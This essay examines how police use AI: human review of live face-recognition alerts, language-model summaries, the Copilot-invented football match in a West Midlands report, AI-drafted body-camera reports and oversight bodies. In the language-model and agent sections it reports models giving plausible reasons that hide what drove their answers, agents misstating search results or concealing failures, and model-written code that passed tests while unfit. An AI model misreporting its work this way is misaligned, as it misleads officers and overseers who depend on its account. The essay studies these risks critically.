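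The officer who would make the approach also needs to be free to refuse. Both the Home Office and British Transport Police leave the final decision to that officer, whatever the operator at the screen thinks. But the transport police generally expect officers to engage if their review supports it, so refusing may take some confidence. Officers need the same freedom after the approach. Shaun Thompson's stop continued although the officers doubted the match. A procedure could require officers to end a stop once they no longer believe the match, unless they have another lawful reason to continue.

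### Cancelling an alert

In Baltimore County, school security staff cancelled a false gun alert, but armed police still came. The software should record everyone who receives an alert and send them any cancellation. Anyone who passes an alert on by phone or radio should add the new recipient to that record. The College of Policing's *Armed deployment* asks firearms commanders to keep reviewing their decisions as information changes, which they can do only if the cancellation reaches them.

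When a dispatcher cancels an alert, officers may not hear the cancellation. Pilots repeat important instructions back to air traffic control so the controller can check that they understood. Officers could do the same with "alert cancelled, no weapon seen", and the dispatcher could keep calling any unit that had not replied. Alerts could also expire after, for example, five minutes unless officers get a fresh confirmation, so that a lost message is less likely to leave them acting on an old alert.

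One named person should also be responsible for the paperwork. After armed police in London stopped the wrong man, neither the firearms officers nor their colleagues gave him the document explaining the stop, because they were confused about whose job it was. The police complaints body, the IOPC, described this in its *Recommendation* (2023), which does not mention any automated alert.

### Recorded reasons and override rates

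Under the Home Office procedure, the operator logs an assessment of each alert, the decision whether to approach, and the outcome. A useful log would also include how long the reviewer looked and what information was on the screen, both of which the software can record automatically, and a short reason for the assessment, such as "same scar on left eyebrow". The reviewer should write the reason before learning the outcome, since it is easy to falsely remember having doubted a match that proved wrong.

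Supervisors often look at the override rate, which is the share of alerts that reviewers reject. If $\pi$ is the precision of the alerts, $k$ the share of false alerts that reviewers catch, and $r$ the share of correct alerts that they wrongly reject, then

$$\text{override rate} = (1-\pi)\,k + \pi r$$

Of London's 2,077 alerts in a year, a perfect reviewer would override ten, or 0.5 per cent, and one who approved everything would override none. The reviewer in the earlier example, who rejected about 310 correct alerts to catch six false ones, would have an override rate of about 15 per cent, which might look conscientious.

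Even when officers reject many alerts, they may reject too few. In London's early trials, officers rejected 38 per cent of the alerts that Fussey and Murray assessed but still stopped 14 people whom the system had wrongly identified. A high rejection rate may mean that the software is poor, the threshold is too low or reviewers distrust good alerts, while a low rate may mean that the software is excellent or reviewers have stopped checking properly. Planted errors help the force tell these explanations apart because it knows the right answers. A large difference between the rates of reviewers who see similar alerts is also worth investigating, as is a fall in the rate when neither the software nor the threshold has changed.

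If an operator wrongly rejects a correct alert, police statistics record it as the software's mistake. Under the College of Policing definitions, an alert counts as false if the operator rejects it after comparing the pictures, even though nobody has spoken to the person. Someone else could review a sample of the rejected pictures, but only before they are deleted. British Transport Police normally delete biometric data from matches within 24 hours of a deployment and camera footage within 31 days, while the debrief may take place up to 31 days after the deployment.

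### A procedure for a live face alert

1. Before the deployment, the commander decides what an alert can justify, how many alerts the reviewers can handle and when an alert expires.
2. The software shows the passer-by's face to two reviewers at separate screens, without the score, the name or the reason for listing. Each notes the main features, then sees the watchlist photograph and records "same", "different" or "can't tell", with a reason.
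3. If both answer "same", the software reveals the reason for listing and any safety warning. Otherwise the alert ends, although the commander may have officers watch someone who could pose a grave threat while they seek other information.
4. An officer on the street receives the camera picture and the words "possible match, identity not confirmed", and decides whether to approach.
5. The officer checks that this is the person in the camera picture, explains the stop and asks for a name. If the answers or the person's appearance remove the officer's belief in the match, the stop ends.
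6. Before a search, arrest or detention, the officer needs evidence of identity besides the face, and confirmation from the court or force concerned that the person is still wanted. If danger makes it impossible to wait and the officer has lawful grounds to act, these checks follow immediately.
7. Any cancellation goes to everyone who received the alert, and each of them repeats it back.
8. The officer reports the outcome to both reviewers. Before the force deletes the pictures, someone who took no part in the decisions re-examines a sample of rejected alerts.

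Police already use parts of this procedure. Officers review live alerts before stopping anyone, and Fussey and Murray's count shows that this prevented some wrongful stops. Written policies usually include further checks before an arrest, but nobody seems to have published how often officers make them. The Home Office tried two reviewers in sequence at Holyhead in November 2025, but the trial produced no false alerts for them to catch, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*.

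Noting features before the comparison and hiding the other reviewer's answer come from forensic science. Planted errors come from airport security, and repeating a cancellation back comes from air traffic control. Apparently no one has published a field test of any of these methods with live police alerts, or of the whole procedure.

A force could test the blind comparison in a classroom with about 240 planted false alerts. Reviewers would see the score and the reason for listing for half of them, and only the faces for the rest. If hiding this information cut the share of false alerts they passed from 30 per cent to 15 per cent, the test would detect the difference about four times in five. The force would also need to include 4,800 correct alerts, or 20 for every false one, because with fewer, reviewers would expect mistakes and probably look harder than they do at work. At 15 seconds per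 alert, the reviewing would take about 21 hours in total, shared among all the reviewers.

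## When a language model writes the intelligence

The reviewer of a face alert has one question to answer, and a force can plant false alerts to measure how often reviewers get it wrong. A language model instead gives an officer paragraphs of prose. Given a different typed instruction, the same model will summarise a witness statement, rank incoming reports or assess how dangerous a suspect is. This makes it general-purpose AI, whereas face recognition is a narrow tool that does one task. Relins and Birks (2026), researchers at the University of Leeds, argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the usual safeguards, including human review, were designed for narrow tools and do not work for general-purpose AI.

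### Errors the reader cannot see

A 100-page file on a household might contain three reports of a man threatening his partner, while a model's one-page summary mentions only two. Everything in the summary is true, but a supervisor who reads only that page may judge the risk to be moderate, and has no sign that anything is missing. The omission is harder to notice than an invented threat, which would appear on the page, where someone might question it.

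A supervisor cannot judge how far to trust the summary from a single error rate. If it contains 40 statements, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all 40 will be right only about 67 per cent of the time. But that calculation counts a misspelt street and a wrong suspect equally, and it leaves out omissions, such as a missing threat. To count omissions, a force would first have to decide which facts the summary needed, and that depends on how the reader will use it. A summary that is adequate for a shift handover might be dangerous in a decision about protecting a child.

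Bias is also harder to measure in a language model than in a face matcher, where testers can compare error rates between groups. A language model may describe one person as "aggressive" and another who behaved the same way as "distressed". Neither word can be counted as an error, but the two descriptions could give a reader very different impressions of the two people.

An officer can ask the model for its reasons, but those may not be what produced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A) and gave plausible reasons for their choices that did not mention the pattern. Those models are now old, but Relins and Birks cite 2025 research that found similar rationalisations from commercial models in realistic use.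 If a model's assessment lists a man's convictions as the reason he is high risk, the officer can check the convictions but not whether they produced the assessment.

### Why checking can mean doing the work again

The central argument in the paper, a preprint that other researchers have not yet reviewed, is about time:

1. With a narrow tool, the person and the software do different jobs. The software produces a score with a known error rate, and the person adds context and decides what to do.
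2. A language model that writes an analysis does the person's own job of selecting what matters and drawing a conclusion from it.
3. To spot a mistake in the analysis, a reviewer must already know the right answer or work it out from the same material.
4. A reviewer who already knows it had no need of the model, and one who works it out spends the time that the model was supposed to save.
5. A force can therefore have the full saving or a full check, but not both.

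A quick read is a poor way to check a summary, because fluent prose is no sign of accuracy. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Those experiments tested political persuasion, so they don't show that a well-written burglary summary is more likely to be wrong than a clumsy one, only that good writing is no reason to trust a summary.

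Many policies require stricter checks when the stakes are high. But a supervisor can rely on a routine incident summary months later to decide whether a child is at risk. The paper suggests treating all policing as high stakes.

The paper recommends that official guidance say which of its rules apply to general-purpose AI, and that forces choose a narrow tool wherever one would do the job. A general-purpose model should still count as one if it is sold as a "burglary summariser", and so should a larger system that uses such a model for a single step. The paper also recommends that police pause operational use until researchers have developed tests for specific police tasks and have enough results to show how the models behave in them. An independent regulator should decide when the evidence is good enough, and review that decision when a supplier changes the model. The paper argues that no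 existing body has all the powers and expertise this needs, though it describes Britain's new national police AI centre as a step towards it.

They want the pause now because tools are hard to withdraw once staff depend on them and ministers have promised savings. But they say that each use of general-purpose AI needs its own evidence, generated "under operational conditions", which is difficult during a pause on operational use. Forces could avoid much of this difficulty by running a model on closed cases, or alongside staff on live ones without letting anyone act on its output.

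### Tasks that are cheaper to check than to do

The third step of the argument is too strong for some tasks. An investigator might need days to find the one message on a seized phone that mentions a meeting place, but only seconds to read it once software has found it. Summaries can have some of the same advantage if every statement links to the passage it came from. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each link could check 40 statements in 20 minutes, while reading the whole file might take four hours.

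This would catch invented and distorted statements, but not the third threat in the household file, because no link leads to a passage that the summary ignored. To look for omissions, the reviewer has to go back to the file. If $T$ is the time needed to read all of it, $s$ the share that the reviewer rereads at random, $n$ the number of links, $c$ the time to check each one and $m$ the number of important omissions, then on average

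$$\text{time saved} = T(1-s) - nc, \qquad \text{omissions still hidden} = m(1-s)$$

Rereading a quarter of the four-hour file still saves two hours and 40 minutes, but leaves three-quarters of the omissions undetected. So Relins and Birks are right that the two benefits compete, but a force can have some of each. It can also make the rereading more useful by choosing the parts where an omission would do the most harm, such as past reports of violence.

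When a collection of evidence is very large, checking what software missed is far harder than checking what it found. Avon and Somerset Police tried an AI tool called Söze on 27 complex cases in 2024. Sky News reported that it went through the evidence in 30 hours, which the force estimated might take a person up to 81 years. Such a tool may produce a lead that nobody would otherwise have found, and a detective can check that lead by ordinary means. Because no one can check a report that the files contain nothing else of interest, the tool is much safer to use for reopening a case than for closing one.

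One objection is that this argument would also rule out human analysts, since a superintendent who reads an analyst's summary doesn't redo the work either. But the superintendent can ask the analyst what she left out, knows how reliable her earlier work was, and can expect her to remember why she reached a conclusion. A model can answer the same questions, but its answer may be another rationalisation. A force could still build a track record for a model by comparing its summaries with careful human ones, as long as it repeated the comparison for each new version.

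Errors are easiest to measure when the task has a definite answer, such as listing every telephone number in a statement. The paper would still treat a model used this way as general-purpose AI, and it warns that passing a test may not be enough. It cites a 2025 study in which code written by models often passed automatic tests but was unfit for use. That problem is less likely with a list of telephone numbers. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger for assessments of how dangerous someone is than for extraction and search, where a force can measure the errors and check each result against its source.

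### The football match that never took place

In autumn 2025 a safety advisory group run by Birmingham City Council had to advise on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police recommended barring away supporters, largely because of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. The group accepted the recommendation on 16 October. The Prime Minister called this the wrong decision, and the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October, using a written police report.

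That report said that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. No such match took place, and West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), reported that an interviewee from the force told his inspectors the mistake was "an AI hallucination", the result of a search with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models.

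Several people could have caught the error. The silver commander prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. But the force had not put all the material through its intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The advisory group then received the report as expert advice.

The error came to light before its origin did. MPs asked about the match on 1 December, after the Sunday Times questioned other parts of the report. Craig Guildford, then chief constable, blamed "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he told them that his force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this by letter six days later. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he did not intentionally mislead MPs, because nobody had told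 him about Copilot, but that he showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

The invented match can't have caused the original decision, which the group had made eight days before it received the report. Other AI output may have played a part. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the questionable claims in a police letter of 10 October came from an AI search. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in their briefing on 16 October, but thought the commanders would have had the errors in mind when they recommended the ban.

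| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match | Copilot |
| 5,000 Dutch officers policed the Amsterdam match | Dutch police said 1,200 | Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption"; Dutch police had used it about Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | Unclear, possibly an AI search |
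| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Unclear |

Many of the force's failings had nothing to do with software. An officer threw away his handwritten notes of the conversation with the Dutch police. The force did not consult any other country's police about Maccabi's more recent away matches, and it spoke to Birmingham's Jewish community only after recommending the ban. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected how the force judged the Maccabi fans and how strongly it argued for excluding them. Officers may have seen less need to check a fictitious match that fitted their existing view.

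The error about the match is poor support for the claim that checking means redoing the work, because anyone could have checked it against a list of fixtures in a minute. The report's lack of balance supports the claim better. The inspectors gathered about 200 documents and carried out 20 interviews to judge the report's balance, though they were also examining other matters. The force could have written an equally one-sided report without Copilot.

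The force already had a policy on Copilot. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, found minutes of a September 2025 ethics panel meeting at which an assistant chief constable said the policy was written and training was still being prepared. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot for the report was unauthorised.

Guildford announced his retirement after the Home Secretary said she had no confidence in him. His temporary successor switched off Copilot on his first day, according to a statement reposted in Briefly's *Copilot banged up after AI hallucinates football violence*. In August the police complaints body, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

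A separate case concerns the reasons police record for their decisions. The IOPC (2026) is investigating a Derbyshire detective who allegedly used AI to assess risk, create policy decisions and justify decisions. If the allegation is true, a supervisor who checked the recorded reasons would have mistaken a model's reasons for the detective's. Derbyshire Constabulary had allowed officers to use Copilot to draft reports and summarise information, provided they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. It is hard to see how anyone could summarise a real case without entering such data. In October the IOPC warned police chiefs that unclear rules on AI could lead officers to commit misconduct by accident.

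### Reports drafted from body-worn cameras

American police have gone further and let software write the first version of an officer's own report. The best-known product is Draft One, launched in 2024 by Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras. It transcribes the audio from a body-worn camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The draft has bracketed gaps for details that the officer must add. The officer then edits the text and signs a statement accepting responsibility for it. Departments can also set the software to insert obvious errors to test whether officers are reading the draft.

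Officers can check these drafts better than most users can check a language model's output, because they were there and remember things that the microphone did not record. In Heber City, Utah, a model wrote in a draft report that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Any officer would notice that, but a sentence that attributes one man's words to his brother is easier to overlook, especially at the end of a shift with six reports to finish.

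When an officer writes a report from memory, a court can compare it with the recording as a second account. This comparison is less useful when the officer edits and signs an AI draft made from the recording, because the officer's account then partly depends on the recording and the officer may come to remember events as the draft describes them. The American Civil Liberties Union has opposed AI-drafted reports partly for this reason. Prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, told police in 2024 that they would not accept such reports because they feared officers would certify errors they had not noticed.

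Judging how carefully officers edit a draft requires comparing it with the signed report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep the original draft. An Axon product manager had explained that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Without the draft, a defence lawyer can't tell which words the officer chose, and if an officer blames the software for a false sentence, no one can check.

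The evidence that these tools save time is mixed. Axon advertises large savings reported by its customers, and a sergeant in Heber City said that AI saved him six to eight hours a week. But *No Man's Hand* (Adams et al., 2024), a randomised trial covering 755 reports at a New Hampshire police department, found that the software did not significantly reduce writing time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant saving in a three-month trial. The software has probably improved since the New Hampshire trial, and some officers may gain more than others. A newer trial would need to measure accuracy as well as time, since officers could save time by editing less carefully.

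Two American states have passed laws on police reports written with AI. Utah's 2025 law requires a notice on any report that AI wrote wholly or partly, and the officer must certify that they have checked it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice and signature. Departments there must also keep the first draft for as long as the final report, with a record of who used the software and which recordings it drew on. California's law is more useful because the saved draft lets a defence lawyer or an auditor measure what the officer changed, while a reader learns from the notice alone only that mistakes of this kind are possible.

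### Agents that search for themselves

Draft One works from one recording. A software agent is a language model that chooses its own next steps and can operate other programs. An agent asked to find who is behind a series of van thefts might search number-plate readings, crime reports and custody records, then name a suspect and propose a visit to his home.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains why people find agents hard to supervise. An agent produces plans, searches and results faster than anyone can read them. If it asks for permission at every step, people stop paying attention to what they are approving. An agent may also invent or misstate a search result, and its account of its work may conceal a failure. The paper reports that even experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. It argues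 for better design and draws largely on research outside policing.

Links to sources help reviewers check summaries, but they can fail to reveal that an agent has matched a record to the wrong person. If two men share a name, the agent might treat one man's custody record as the other's. The documents it then found under that record would be genuine, so a reviewer who opened each link would see support for the sentence beside it and might approve a visit to the wrong man. The reviewer most needs to see where the agent joined the two records, and the date of birth or address that justified the match.

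A person can still check much of the agent's work if the system is built for it. The police databases can log each search and its results, so reviewers need not rely on the agent's own account. The log can also show which databases the agent did not search or could not open, which matters when it reports that it found nothing. A force can let an agent read records but not add to them, change them or send officers anywhere. This keeps the agent's summary out of the records, where a later search could return it as if it were a second source. The force can then ask for one careful approval before anyone acts against a person, instead of dozens of quick ones along the way. The model's actual reasons would remain hidden, but the reviewer could ignore its narrative and judge whether the records alone justify the visit.

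## Who decides which tools are admitted

West Midlands Police had apparently not authorised anyone to use Copilot for the report on Maccabi's fans, but staff could still open the tool. The Metropolitan Police had a similar problem with Auror, a platform on which shops share reports of suspected shoplifters. Its use there began as a pilot in 2023, and Professional Security's *Data protection watchdog reprimands Met* reports that the force had not formally bought or approved it. Officers and staff had about 500 accounts by the time the force suspended it in September 2024. That year they uploaded details of 179 people, including three under 18, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator.

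Gatekeeping means deciding which tools and datasets police may use, for what purposes and on what conditions. It involves three decisions before a tool produces anything for an officer to check: whether the force may have the tool; what the tool is for and which records it may search; and whether a particular search may go ahead.

| Gate | Who decides in Detroit | Who decides in England and Wales | What they should ask for |
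|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Police department, with a council vote on the contract | Usually the force | Independent tests in similar conditions, and results without the tool |
| Purpose or dataset | Board of Police Commissioners | Usually the force | How serious the crimes are, who is in the records, and whether a less intrusive method would work |
| Search | Police analysts | Police officers and operators | Facts linking the person pictured to the crime, and a good enough picture |

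The National Physical Laboratory's tests can help a force choose face-matching software, but they can't show whether catching shoplifters justifies scanning everyone on a shopping street. That depends on how people weigh privacy against arrests, so elected representatives have a better claim to decide it than engineers or police officers. But representatives could not realistically examine every detective's request, so a trained analyst should decide whether a particular blurred picture is worth searching.

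All these gatekeepers can refuse a tool in principle. But New Statesman reports that British police forces largely decide for themselves which AI tools to buy and use, so the force that wants a tool is usually the one that approves it.

Police may also extend an approved system to one related problem after another. Each extension is easy to defend, but nobody ever approves them all together. *Policing in a digital age* (Kirchmaier and O'Connell, 2026) calls this purpose drift. The paper discusses platforms that police would share with health and social services. It calls for a permanent board, representing everyone who contributes data, with the power to prohibit uses that nobody foresaw at the start.

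### Detroit's first policy

Detroit police bought facial recognition software in 2017 for $1 million and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The city's Board of Police Commissioners, a civilian body, approved the first policy in 2019. The board's powers include supervisory control of the department and the right to subpoena witnesses, according to Detroit Documenters' *Board of Police Commissioners*.

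The 2019 policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and it banned live and mobile use. An analyst had to verify any match and get a supervisor's approval, and a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest.

Three people sued Detroit after facial recognition misidentified them. Police linked Robert Williams to a 2018 theft from a Shinola shop by running a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's surveillance video. They then showed six photographs to an employee who had not been there during the theft, and who picked Williams. His lawsuit alleged that the city had no facial recognition policy when police ran the search, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. The software also misidentified Michael Oliver in 2019, although he had tattoos covering his arms and the suspect did not.

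If the 2019 policy had been in force, analysts should have refused the search for Williams, because shoplifting is not a violent crime. Porcha Woodruff's case is a better test of the policy, which was more than three years old when police arrested her for robbery and carjacking in February 2023. She was eight months pregnant, and they held her for 11 hours. The policy permitted searches for robbery suspects, so the search complied with it. The rule on arrests failed, because detectives could satisfy it by adding a photo line-up to the match. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology to such line-ups.

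The limits on purpose may not have been fully effective either. A few of the 115 requests detectives made in 2020 concerned arson or damage to property, which the policy did not seem to cover. It is unclear whether analysts refused these requests.

### What the settlement changed

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The agreement requires independent evidence for line-ups and warrants, a restriction that would have applied to Woodruff's case. The full terms, several of which concern who can refuse approval, are in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

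Analysts in the Crime Intelligence Unit must reject a request if any of these applies:

- The detective has not given a name, rank and command.
- The detective has not confirmed completing the training.
- The crime is not a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion.
- There is no reasonable suspicion that the person pictured had a role in the crime.
- The picture is not good enough.

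If an analyst finds a possible match, a second analyst and a supervisor must also approve it. The detective then needs written approval from two commanders before making an arrest or asking for a warrant. Breaking the policy is major misconduct, and the stated penalty is dismissal.

The rules also deal with mistakes that an approving officer might not notice. Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a line-up, which would have excluded the employee who picked Williams. The line-up can't include the photograph that the software found. Analysts must also record how many other pictures of the matched person were in the database. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the software returns only one, the resemblance may come from the angle or lighting in that picture.

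Analysts normally search police mugshots, but they need a supervisor's approval to have Michigan State Police search the state's larger database.

Detroit's police need the board's approval for every change to their facial recognition policy, and until June 2028 the city may not even propose weakening the new protections. A federal judge can enforce the settlement agreement until then. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the rules the best in the nation for police who insist on using the technology, though the ACLU negotiated them and would prefer that police not use it at all.

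### Nine searches in a year

Detroit police's facial recognition searches peaked at 136 in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. They fell to 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department attributes the fall to the stricter policies. The settlement can't account for all of it, because the police chief had already tightened the rules in August 2023.

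Some people see the fall in searches as proof that the controls work. Victoria Camille, a board member, told BridgeDetroit that facial recognition should be a "last resort". Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer in the Williams case, said that police now used it only in the rare circumstances the policy allows, although he thinks the right number of searches is zero.

Fewer searches expose fewer people to a false match, but this doesn't show that each search has become safer. Woodruff's is the only wrongful arrest known to have come from the 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023. At that rate, nine searches would have about a one-in-40 chance of producing another, so Detroit would probably have had no wrongful arrest from those nine searches even under its old rules.

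The other interpretation is that the rules have made a useful tool marginal. Police say it still helps them identify suspects. David Martin, a professor at Wayne State University, told BridgeDetroit that their earlier use looked "pretty judicious", since the number of searches equalled only about 1 per cent of the city's violent crimes that year.

The results have changed as well as the number of searches. About 60 per cent of the 2020 requests produced a possible match, compared with one of the nine searches in 2025. If the chance of a match were still 60 per cent, nine searches would produce one match or none only about one time in 260. Perhaps the second analyst now rejects weak matches that would once have gone to a detective, in which case the rules are working well. Or detectives may use the tool only when the pictures are very poor, and skip it in cases where it could have helped because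 they want to avoid the paperwork.

The board can't tell which from the reports it receives. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the second week of September shows seven searches so far that year, one possible match and no breaches of policy. It also gives the crimes, the source of each picture and the race and sex of the person in it. But it leaves out the requests that analysts refused and what happened after the match. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. Without those data, nobody can say how many violent offenders the stricter rules have left unidentified, if any.

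### Analysts who replace the forecast

Detroit's analysts can refuse a search on written grounds, but analysts elsewhere have become gatekeepers without anyone planning it. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva spent 31 months observing Dutch police for *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2022). The police had a system that forecast where crimes such as burglary would occur, and intelligence officers were assigned to explain its forecasts to police managers.

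At first these officers just passed the forecasts on. Managers wanted to know why the software had picked a place, but the model was too opaque for the officers to find out, so they began to work out their own explanations from other police information. Eventually they chose which forecasts to pass on and replaced some with their own judgement.

The analysts' changes to the forecasts may have improved the advice, since an analyst may know that police have already caught the burglar behind a cluster of break-ins. But they make the software very hard to evaluate. If burglary falls, the force may credit the forecasts and renew the contract, although the patrols were following the analysts' versions. A force could keep each original forecast beside the analyst's version and later compare both with what happened, which might show that it needs the analysts and not the software.

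### Ethics committees and city councils

West Midlands Police and the area's police and crime commissioner set up Britain's best-known police data ethics committee in 2019. The committee reviews projects and publishes its advice, but the chief constable decides whether to follow it. Publication gives the advice some influence. In 2020 *Wired* used the committee's papers to report that a Home Office-funded model for predicting serious violence had a coding error, which had made it look much more accurate than it was. Police never deployed the model.

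An advisory committee depends on the force's attention. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024), two people from the force's data laboratory sent apologies for the March meeting, and the chair asked whether a senior police representative would attend in future.

*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the committee and found that its work did not impede operational policing, according to Northumbria University. Marion Oswald led the research and also chaired the committee, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing. The finding is also ambiguous, since a committee might cause no delay because it works efficiently or because the force can proceed regardless of its advice.

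The committee's work has since broadened. The *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* lists language models and predictive tools among the subjects the panel considered. The panel knew about the force's Copilot policy before the invented football match appeared in a police report, but it had no control over what staff typed into the software.

Some American cities give the decision to elected councillors, whom voters can remove if they dislike the result. In Oakland and San Francisco, police must publish a report on a surveillance tool's likely effects and win a council vote before they acquire it. New York's weaker law requires police to publish a policy and invite comments but gives the council no vote. In San Diego, a privacy board advises the council before it votes. In 2023 the council approved a plan for streetlight cameras and number-plate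 readers that the board had opposed.

Refusing to admit a tool may not stop police from getting its results from someone else. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers had since asked other agencies to run searches for them. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance restricted facial recognition to searches for suspects in specific serious crimes. The *Post* found in 2025 that a private non-profit with its own cameras had been sending live facial recognition alerts to officers' phones.

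Detroit relies on another agency too. Its police have spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022 and can use Michigan State Police's system instead. They say they include these searches in their reports to the board. BridgeDetroit tried to check this with the state police, who asked for $1,000 to produce the records. Detroit's rule on arrests covers any lead from facial recognition, whoever ran the search, so it is harder to evade than a ban on owning the software. But the rule doesn't bind the other Michigan forces that use the state system.

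### What a regulator can order

The ICO has stronger legal powers than an ethics committee, but it mostly examines tools that police already use. It audited police facial recognition in England and Wales with the forces' consent and made 107 recommendations, according to its *Facial recognition in policing*. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that forces fully accepted 93 of them and partly accepted 14. These figures are better evidence of cooperation than of improvement, because a force can accept a recommendation without carrying it out.

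Greater Manchester Police had no policy for using the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what in retrospective searches. The ICO also found that only some police boards discussed facial recognition as a regular agenda item. Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner, argues that boards should treat biometric data like money and know how much they hold, where it came from and who has access to it (*Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*).

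The November 2026 audit of the Metropolitan Police produced 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective searches, three of which were urgent. Biometric Update quotes the audit as finding that the force's data protection officer "appears to be detached from the oversight and management" of retrospective searches. The ICO still rated both uses "reasonable", the same rating it gave West Yorkshire. It did not examine the phone app for identifying people in the street. The force was still developing the app, so it was the one tool an audit could have influenced before officers began using it.

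The ICO can be slow to use its power to give orders. It issued an enforcement notice over Auror in September 2026, two years after the Metropolitan Police suspended the platform and eight months after the force brought it back with a contract, training and a risk assessment. The notice could still prevent similar cases, because it requires the force to improve how it approves outside services and to test its controls regularly.

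Britain's biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, William Webster, has even less power. He advises on the Home Secretary's code of practice and has no control over where police use facial recognition. Essex Police, for example, made their own decision to pause their live cameras over a problem with the algorithm.

### One centre for 43 forces

The government thinks Britain's main problem is that each police force decides for itself which tools to admit. Its January 2026 white paper on police reform, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*, said that this leaves policing "radically under-utilising technology and data". Forces pay separately to test similar products, and a tool that works in one county may take years to reach the next.

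Delay in admitting a tool can hurt victims. The Home Office's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* describes a kidnapping case in which software went through 800 hours of footage in three hours and helped produce an early guilty plea. The government chose to publicise this success, but without the software a detective would still have had 800 hours to watch. Gikay adds that bans and moratoria prevent police from gathering the evidence that good regulation needs.

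Pooling results across forces also makes a bad system easier to detect. London's live cameras give about one false alert per 300,000 faces. If a small force scanned 50,000 faces with a system ten times worse, it would have nearly a one-in-five chance of seeing no false alerts, and might conclude that the system was excellent. If 43 forces each scanned 50,000 faces and combined their results, they would expect about 72 false alerts from the bad system and about seven from one as good as London's.

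A police force that can't test a product properly has to trust the company selling it. ShotSpotter's accuracy figure, for example, depended on customers reporting its mistakes. New York had tried Evolv's weapon scanners in the subway when, in 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of making false claims about how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing.

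The government launched a national centre called Police.AI in June 2026. According to techUK's *New national AI policing centre set to help forces benefit from technology*, it will test products, offer the approved ones to all 43 forces in England and Wales, and keep a public register of the AI each force uses. The government first announced £115 million for the centre over three years, but at the launch the Home Office gave the centre's budget as £75 million, within a £140 million AI programme.

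Central approval is also risky, because a mistake reaches every force at once. The demographic bias in the Police National Database's face-matching software, for example, affected forces across the country. Local conditions matter too, as the railway trial showed, so a force can't use a national test to predict what share of its own alerts will be correct.

Police.AI also has a conflict of interest. Ministers want it to speed up the use of AI and free the equivalent of 3,000 officers, so it has a reason to approve tools. Daragh Murray, who observed London's early facial recognition trials, told New Statesman that without a legal framework, Police.AI's safeguards would amount to self-regulation. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* reports that the government has since promised an independent regulator for police facial recognition. That regulator's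 remit may not cover a language model that summarises evidence.

In the centre's first big trials, planned for 2026–27, up to ten forces will test AI that sorts and summarises digital evidence. The Home Office has already said that every force will then get the tools in 2027, but not what result would stop that. The Metropolitan Police likewise plan to put fixed facial recognition cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, after a six-month pilot in Croydon whose full evaluation had not appeared by early November.

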